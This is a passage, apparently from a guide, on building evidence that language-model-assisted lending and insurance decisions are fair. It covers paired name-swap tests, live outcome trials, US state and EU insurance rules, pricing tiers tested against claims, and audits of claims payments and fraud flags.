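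The lender should file its **vendor documents**, including the contract, the name and date of the model version, the developer's published test results and its answers to the lender's questions. The lender should also file the questions that the developer declined to answer, as evidence that it asked and to identify the gaps its own tests had to fill. A developer's general claim that its model is fair has little value, because the developer never tested the model with this prompt on these statements. The lender should keep its prompt in the same file, with every change dated.

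**Paired tests.** The lender takes past statements in which an overdraft lasted only a few days, and makes two versions of each with names typical of White and Black customers. It then checks whether the summary mentions that the overdraft was brief, which helps the applicant. Before starting, it decides to tolerate a difference of up to 2 percentage points. In 1,200 pairs, the summary omits the fact only from the Black version 50 times and only from the White version 34 times. The difference is 1.3 points, and McNemar's statistic is

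$$\frac{(50-34)^2}{50+34}\approx 3.0,$$

which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. A careless lender would file this as proof of fairness. But the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points, so the true difference could be larger than the lender said it would accept.

The lender therefore runs 4,000 new pairs and finds 150 and 130 omissions. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.2, within the limit. The lender puts both tests in the file, because a lender that kept testing and filed only the result it liked would eventually pass whatever the model did. The lender should also change the payees in some pairs, for example by replacing a Polish grocer with another shop and keeping the amounts the same.

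Regulation B gives lenders a privilege for self-tests, which can keep the results from regulators and people who sue. It covers only tests that create new information, such as paired tests with altered files, not analyses of existing loan records. If the results show a likely violation, the lender must also take corrective action to qualify. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the results to a regulator or uses them to defend itself. Before testing, the lender therefore has to decide with its lawyers whether it wants evidence it can show or a private check.

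The lender has no record of race for these loans, so it checks live outcomes using race estimated from names and addresses, with the errors described earlier. To test whether the summaries contribute to any gap, it withholds them from a random half of 6,000 applications over six months, and underwriters read those applicants' statements themselves. Each half has about 2,400 applicants from group A and 600 from group B.

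| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the summary | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Without it | 71% | 67% | 4 points |

The summaries seem to add 1 point to the gap, with a 95 percent interval from about −5 to 7 points before counting errors in the estimates of race, so the trial can rule out only a large effect. The file needs both kinds of test because the paired test is precise but covers only one fact in the summary, while the live figures are rough but cover the whole decision. Under the amended Regulation B, the 5-point gap is not itself a violation, but the lender still needs to understand it because some of its customers borrow for home repairs and some live in states with stricter laws.

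**Accuracy of reasons.** Suppose a model's summary of a baker's bank statements lists monthly transfers to her own savings account as loan repayments. The underwriter believes the summary and refuses her for "excessive obligations". That reason accurately describes what the underwriter considered, so it may satisfy the commentary to Regulation B, but it is false. She can correct it only if the notice includes a detail she can check against her statements, such as "repayments of $900 a month", rather than just "excessive obligations".

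The lender has staff check the reasons given in 400 refusals against the applicants' bank statements. They find errors in 6 of 200 cases from group A (3 percent) and 18 of 200 from group B (9 percent). If the true error rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in only one or two of every hundred such samples, so the lender should investigate. It might find that the model handles transfers abroad badly. From then on, underwriters must attach the relevant lines of the statement to every reason. The lender also compares how specific the reasons are for each group, because models can give one group vaguer reasons even when denial rates match.

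To test whether a stated reason decided a case, the lender can remove the problem from a copy of the file and give it to a second underwriter. If a baker was refused because of supposed repayments, for example, and the second underwriter also refuses the application with those repayments removed, something else was probably involved. Because underwriters often disagree, one such case is weak evidence, but a pattern across fifty cases would be much stronger.

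The lender compared its system, which writes summaries under headings, with two alternatives, a free-form summary from the same model and ordinary software that only adds up deposits and payments. The software never reads the customer's name, so changing the name in a paired test cannot affect its output. But it could not show that an overdraft was brief or that a bad month followed a burst pipe, and on 2,000 past loans, underwriters who had only the totals were worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The free-form summary was no more accurate than the one with headings and had a wider gap, so the lender kept the headings. Another lender might reasonably have preferred the software, so the file should record the figures and the reasoning as well as the choice. It should also list options the lender considered but did not test, such as a model from another developer.

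A named executive signs the decision to use the model, after a review by someone who did not choose or build the system. SR 26-2 calls such a review "effective challenge" and says the reviewer should have enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change. The guidance does not cover this lender's language model, but the lender can easily adopt the idea. The approval should list what remains unproved, so that the executive knows which risks they are accepting. It should also state when the model will be withdrawn, for instance if a new test puts the difference in omitted facts above 2 points.

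The retests follow the schedule set out earlier for changes to the model, the prompt and the applicants. Legal events should also trigger a review, including a ruling in the Massachusetts suit, a loan product that falls under the Fair Housing Act, and a move into a new state.

The lender should keep the statements, the summary, the prompt and the test results for five years, subject to privacy law, because applicants have that long to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B requires it to keep application records for only 25 months for consumers and 12 months for small businesses. A lender that deletes everything at the legal minimum could face a claim over a summary it no longer has, written by a model that the developer has since withdrawn.

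## Producing evidence of fairness for insurance decisions

An insurer needs much the same evidence file as a lender, but a gap between groups means something different. A lender has to explain why it charges one group more, while an insurer charges people different prices on purpose because some are likely to cost it more. The main question about an insurance price is therefore whether it matches the customer's expected claims, meaning the average amount the insurer pays out for customers of that kind. This question doesn't apply when somebody makes a claim, because the insurer owes the same amount to any two people with the same policy and the same damage.

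### When a difference in price is justified

A monopoly could charge everyone the same premium, as Chhun and colleagues point out, but competition makes that hard. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected claims of $400 a year and half have $600, and it charges them all $500 (ignoring expenses). A rival that can tell the two halves apart can win over the lower-cost half by offering them $450, leaving the first insurer to collect $500 each from customers with expected claims of $600.

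US states, which do most insurance regulation, allow insurers to price by risk. Their laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Traditionally, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if customers with the same expected costs pay different prices. An insurer can defend a price difference with data showing that it follows from a difference in expected claims and expenses, which is called actuarial justification. Charging loyal customers more because they rarely shop around has no such justification, since loyalty doesn't make them more expensive to insure.

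Insurers cannot use some characteristics even if they predict claims. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in insurance* (Hu and Boumezoued, 2025), a guide for the actuarial firm Milliman, lists race and religion as prohibited in all five types of US insurance it compares. Sex is generally permitted in life insurance, while the rules for car insurance vary by state. But in most states an insurer can use a neutral factor that raises the average price for one racial group, as long as the factor predicts claims.

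This standard is easier to abuse with a language model. Suppose the model reads customers' emails and gives each customer a risk score that predicts claims. The score might predict claims only because it reflects ethnicity and the ethnic groups happen to have different average claims. The insurer can check whether the score still predicts claims among customers of the same ethnicity. If it doesn't, the score is probably a substitute for ethnicity, and its overall correlation with claims is a poor defence.

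### The Test-Achats ruling

In the European Union, insurers cannot use sex to set prices, however well it predicts claims. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women but let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics on the difference in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption, and the EU's highest court struck it down in 2011 because it had no end date. Since 21 December 2012, a man and a woman who are alike in every other relevant way must pay the same price for a new policy.

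The ruling does not require men and women to pay the same on average. Suppose a car insurer charges €300 plus €20 for every 1,000 kilometres driven in a year. If men drive 15,000 kilometres on average and women 10,000, the average man pays €600 and the average woman €500. The insurer complies because a man and a woman who drive the same distance pay the same price.

Mileage is easy to justify as a rating factor because driving further causes more accidents, whoever is driving. Occupation is harder to justify. If a language model puts midwives in a cheap tier, the reason may be that midwives are safe drivers or only that most of them are women. A paired test that changes the customer's name and pronouns can show whether those details affect the model's output, but it can't show whether "midwife" is acting as a proxy for sex, because the word stays in both versions. The insurer also has to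 check whether women who are midwives have lower claims than other women.

### Colorado's rules on external data

Colorado has gone further than the traditional standard. Government Technology (2023) reports that a 2021 law, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers and the data systems they use from unfairly discriminating by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Insurers also have to show the state's Division of Insurance how they test for such discrimination.

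The law's definition of unfair discrimination covers the use of external data, or a model using that data, that correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group. The outcome is unfair if it exceeds what the correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can reasonably explain. Insurers can therefore charge a group more only to the extent that its costs justify it.

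External data means information that supplements or replaces traditional underwriting factors. The Casualty Actuarial Society lists credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (records of how someone drives) as examples, and Hu and Boumezoued include occupation. A language model that reads only an insurer's own claim notes may fall outside these rules, though ordinary insurance law still applies.

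The main rule made under the law is Regulation 10-1-1, which requires insurers to govern and document their use of such data and models. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) explains that an amendment extended the rule to private car insurance and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025. Car and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request since 1 July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The rule does not cover home insurance. For the lines it does cover, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* refers to the use of external data "in any insurance practice", which would include claims handling and fraud detection.

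The numerical tests are less settled. AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025) notes that the regulation refers to quantitative testing requirements set by the Division. The Division published a draft of these requirements for life insurance in September 2023, but it was still a proposal when the amended regulation took effect two years later. The draft includes a method of estimating race from first names, surnames and addresses, although Hu and Boumezoued describe the Division as prescribing it.

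Under the draft, a life insurer would estimate applicants' race, then compare approvals and premiums between White applicants and other groups, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. It would have to investigate further if a gap was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in the premium for the same amount of cover.

Requiring both a gap of at least 5 points and statistical significance favours small insurers. Suppose an insurer approves 90 percent of 2,000 White applicants and 85 percent of 200 Black applicants. The gap is 5 points but only 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. This insurer would not have to look further, but a large insurer with the same approval rates would. Any insurer planning to use these thresholds should first check whether the Division has adopted or changed them.

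### The NAIC's bulletin and examination questions

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state insurance regulators, writes model rules that states can adopt. Its 2023 model bulletin tells insurers to have a written programme for managing AI and encourages them to test for errors and bias. An insurer that buys an AI model should investigate the vendor. Where possible, its contract should include audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. If the vendor refuses those terms, the insurer's own tests become its main evidence of fairness.

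The NAIC has also written the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool), a set of questions for state examiners to ask about an insurer's AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began testing it in March 2026.

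The draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) has four parts, which cover how many AI systems the insurer uses, how it governs them, details of its high-risk models and the data behind them. The new version asks insurers to count generative models, other machine learning models and generalised linear models (the statistical formulas insurers have long used for pricing) separately. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the broader scope in September 2026, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its fall meeting. If a language model's score feeds a conventional pricing formula, an examiner using the new version can ask about both.

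An insurer can answer most of the questions on high-risk models without the developer's training data. These include when it last tested the model, how it checked for unfair discrimination and whether it can modify the model. The draft doesn't set a passing mark, so an insurer could answer every question and still have a biased model.

The questions about data are harder to answer. The form has a row for each of 24 types, such as race, education level and voice analysis, where the insurer reports whether that type was used to train or test the model. Insurers are supposed to leave a row blank if they did not use that type. An insurer that rents a language model usually doesn't know what data the developer used, and a blank would wrongly suggest that the developer left the data out. The insurer should write "unknown" and attach the developer's reply along with its own test results.

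### A proposal to regulate vendors directly

A regulator could also ask the vendor for the information. NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), a draft released for comment, would require vendors to register before insurers could use their models for pricing, claims, fraud detection and other work that directly affects consumers. Vendors would agree to give regulators documentation, change logs and the results of any bias tests on request. If a vendor refused access, a state could stop insurers from using the model.

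The draft says vendors must provide sufficient information on training data, but the specific list of what they would agree to hand over at registration does not include training data. Because the draft refers to "any" bias tests, a vendor that never ran one would have nothing to provide. It is also unclear who would register when a software company builds a claims tool around someone else's language model. The software company is the obvious candidate, but it may know no more about the training data than the insurer does.

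The American Council of Life Insurers opposes compulsory registration. On its behalf, Gyger and Bayerle argue in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that the model bulletin already gives useful guidance on vendors. But the bulletin relies on contracts, and a single insurer has little influence over a large developer. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC that testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to obtain. Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the regulators were considering comments that might narrow the registration requirements.

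### New York, Connecticut and the EU supervisor

New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular in July 2024 on external data and AI in underwriting and pricing. As Hu and Boumezoued summarise it, insurers must check whether such data correlates with protected characteristics. If it does, they must justify using it as a business necessity and search every year for a less discriminatory alternative. The circular suggests measures such as the adverse impact ratio but sets no threshold. Under the circular, an insurer cannot rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate, or use the vendor's trade secrets to excuse a vague explanation to a customer.

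Connecticut adopted its own version of the NAIC bulletin in February 2024. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) notes that the state added an annual certification. On 4 December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that a new proposal there would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, as well as ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems.

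The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, published an opinion in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Such AI includes systems for car insurance pricing and most claims handling. Systems that price life and health insurance will fall under the Act's high-risk duties from December 2027. EIOPA expects stricter controls where AI could do more harm, and it holds insurers responsible for the systems they buy.

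| Document | Status | Covers claims | If the vendor withholds its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Binding | Yes | The insurer remains responsible for complying |
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance in states that adopt it | Yes | The insurer investigates the vendor and seeks audit rights |
| NAIC vendor framework | Draft | Yes | A state may stop insurers from using the model |
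| New York circular | Guidance on existing law | No | The vendor's assurance is not enough |
| Connecticut bulletin | Guidance, with annual certification | Yes | Broadly as in the NAIC bulletin |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance on existing law | Yes | The insurer remains responsible and needs other assurance |

None of these regulators accepts a vendor's secrecy as an excuse, so an insurer that cannot see the training data has to show how the model affects the insurer's customers.

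### Testing an occupation tier against claims

Suppose a car insurer has a language model read customers' descriptions of their jobs and sort them into risk tiers. The base price is $500 a year. Customers in one tier pay 30 percent more, or $650. This tier contains delivery drivers and home care workers, perhaps because both drive between addresses all day. Its 20,000 customers have expected claims averaging $650, so the price looks right (again ignoring expenses).

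But the tier includes 2,000 home care workers with expected claims of only $525. They each pay $125 too much. The other 18,000 customers have expected claims of about $664, so they each pay about $14 too little.

The insurer can fairly say that every tier contains some variation and that this one is priced correctly as a whole. Still, claims justify only $25 of the $150 that home care workers pay above the base price. If most of these workers are women or belong to an ethnic minority, a regulator in Colorado could reasonably ask about the other $125.

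The insurer can test the tier with its own records:

1. Save each job description, the tier the model chose and the model version.
2. Match these to several years of claims, including an estimate for claims that are still open.
3. For each occupation in the tier, divide actual claims by the claims that the price assumed. Here the result would be about 0.81 for home care workers and 1.02 for everyone else.
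4. Calculate a confidence interval for each ratio.

If $C$ is a customer's claims, $P$ the part of the price meant to cover them and $G$ the customer's group, the test checks whether

$$E(C\mid P=p,G=a)=E(C\mid P=p,G=b).$$

This is sufficiency applied to amounts of money. Hu and Boumezoued call the version for scores calibration parity.

### Why thin data limits the answer

In practice the insurer doesn't know that the true figure is $525. It has to estimate it from claims, and most customers make none in a given year. Suppose 5.25 percent of home care workers make a claim each year, with an average cost of $10,000 and a standard deviation just as large. The standard deviation of the annual cost per customer is then

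$$\sqrt{0.0525\times 2\times 10{,}000^2}\approx \$3{,}240.$$

That is six times the average cost. The table shows how many customer-years of data the insurer needs. A customer-year is one customer insured for one year.

| Customer-years | 95% interval if claims average $525 | Chance of detecting the overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $383 to $667 | 41% |
| 5,300 | $438 to $612 | 80% |
| 10,000 | $461 to $589 | 97% |

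After one year, the insurer has 2,000 customer-years of data and cannot rule out that $650 is correct. It needs almost three years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the overcharge. For an occupation with 50 customers, it would need more than a century.

The insurer can learn more from the same data by counting claims, because the number of claims varies less than their total cost. A price of $650 implies 130 claims a year from 2,000 customers if the average claim is $10,000. If home care workers make only 105, that is about 2.2 standard deviations below the expected number, which is statistically significant. But this works only if their claims cost as much on average as other people's, which the insurer needs to check separately.

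Actuaries usually deal with limited data by blending a group's own experience with a broader average, a method called credibility weighting. A common rule of thumb gives a group full weight once it has 1,082 claims. Below that, the weight is the square root of the group's claims divided by 1,082, so 105 claims get a weight of $\sqrt{105/1{,}082}$, or 31 percent. With that weight, the insurer gets $611 if it blends the group's $525 with the tier's $650, and $508 if it uses the base price of $500 instead of the tier's.

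The answer therefore depends mostly on the average the insurer chooses. If it chooses the tier's average, it uses the language model's classification to test that same classification. Industry-wide claims data for the occupation would be a better choice.

The claims records also leave out people who found the price too high and went elsewhere. If the safest home care workers found cheaper cover, the ones who stayed would have higher average claims, and the price would look more accurate than it was.

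Old claims remain useful after the model is replaced, which might not be true of records of refused loans. The insurer can run the saved job descriptions through the new version and compare its tiers with the claims those customers made. It can also check for faults straight away, without any claims, by describing the same job as "home health aide", "carer" and "I look after elderly people in their homes" and seeing whether the tier changes.

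The simplest remedy here is to move home care workers into a tier that matches their claims. The insurer could also set the tiers itself and use the model only to match job descriptions to a standard list of occupations. If the overcharged customers were instead a racial group spread across many occupations, the insurer could not give them their own price. It would have to look for a neutral factor, such as annual mileage, that explains their lower claims.

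### Claims payments

An insurer's records of past claims partly reflect how it treated people. If it paid one group 10 percent less for the same damage, that group's claims would look 10 percent cheaper. Hu and Boumezoued cite research finding that home insurers were less likely to pay claims from mostly Black areas.

A 2019 study in *Science* of a commercial health score found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have shown little wrong with the score. Expected cost is a sensible basis for a premium, but a health insurer that uses it to decide who needs treatment may again neglect patients who received too little care in the past.

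The right payment for a particular dented door depends on the policy and the cost of repair, so an insurer can't look it up in an actuarial table and needs somebody to work it out independently. The insurer can give a random sample of settled claims to experienced adjusters who see the evidence but not the claimant's name, the model's output or the original payment.

Suppose adjusters reassess 300 claims from each of two groups. The original payments averaged 96 percent of the reassessed amount in group A and 91 percent in group B. If the percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the 5-point gap has a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 8 points. On a $5,000 claim, 5 points is $250. The adjusters may be biased too, and photographs can reveal a neighbourhood, so two adjusters should assess some of the same claims.

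This comparison covers the whole process. To measure the language model's effect on it, the insurer can run paired tests on old claims. These should use many names for each group, since the earlier experiment on gender in vehicle claims used only one per group. They should also vary the dialect and grammar of the claimant's account of the accident, and compare requests for receipts as well as payments, because a request delays payment.

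A paired test is more informative for claims decisions than for pricing, because no difference in risk could justify paying two identical claims differently. It can still miss bias caused by neutral rules, such as one that rejects any repair claim without a card receipt.

### Fraud flags

When a model flags a claim as possible fraud, an honest claimant may wait weeks for money to repair a car or a roof. The insurer cannot compare the flags with the truth, because it investigates few of the claims that the model doesn't flag. Suppose it has these results for two groups:

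| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged but not confirmed | 400 | 900 |

The insurer caught the same number of frauds in each group but investigated more than twice as many people in group B without confirming fraud. Ten percent of flags in group B were right, compared with 20 percent in group A. That suggests the model flags group B on weaker evidence, although the rates could also differ if group B had more borderline cases.

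The way investigators confirm fraud also needs checking. Investigators who know that the model flagged a claim may look harder for fraud, and they may look harder still at some groups. To check for this, the insurer can mix randomly chosen unflagged claims into their caseload without marking them. This also gives a rough estimate of how much fraud the model misses. If investigators find no fraud in 500 unflagged claims from group A, the rule of three used earlier gives an upper limit of 0.6 percent, or 57 missed frauds among the 9,500 unflagged claims. That limit is high compared with the 100 frauds the model caught, so the insurer would need a larger sample to compare missed fraud between groups.

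Honest customers pay for these checks with their time, so the insurer should pay the sampled claims as usual and investigate in the background.

### What to keep for claims decisions

Imsirovic told the NAIC that insurers most often answer questions about governance by saying that a human is involved, and that he had not seen much documentation. An insurer needs stronger evidence than that, especially since people often follow biased recommendations. For claims and fraud detection, it should keep:

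- **The model's permitted tasks.** The file should state whether the model may summarise, recommend a payment, flag fraud or settle a claim by itself, and how the insurer checks that it does nothing else.
- **Paired test results** for payments, fraud flags, requests for documents and the facts that summaries include, with the prompt and model version.
- **Independent reassessments** of a random sample of claims, including denied ones.
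- **Results by group at each stage**, from the first report to the final payment. These should include the number of days each stage took and the claims that people abandoned.
- **Fraud investigations**, with the share of flags confirmed in each group and the results for unflagged claims.
- **Reasons for denials and reductions**, each linked to a policy term and to the evidence for it. If the stated reason is "damage existed before the accident", the file should contain the photograph or report that supports it.
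- **Complaints and appeals**, including how many succeeded. A low number from one group is weak evidence of fair treatment, because people who struggle with English or distrust the insurer may not complain.
- **Cases in which staff overruled the model**, with their reasons. Imsirovic suggests that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging or stopping a result.
- **Changes made after a bad result.** He calls a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any action weak evidence. A record that the insurer stopped using fraud flags for a month, retested the model and paid the delayed claims would be much more convincing.
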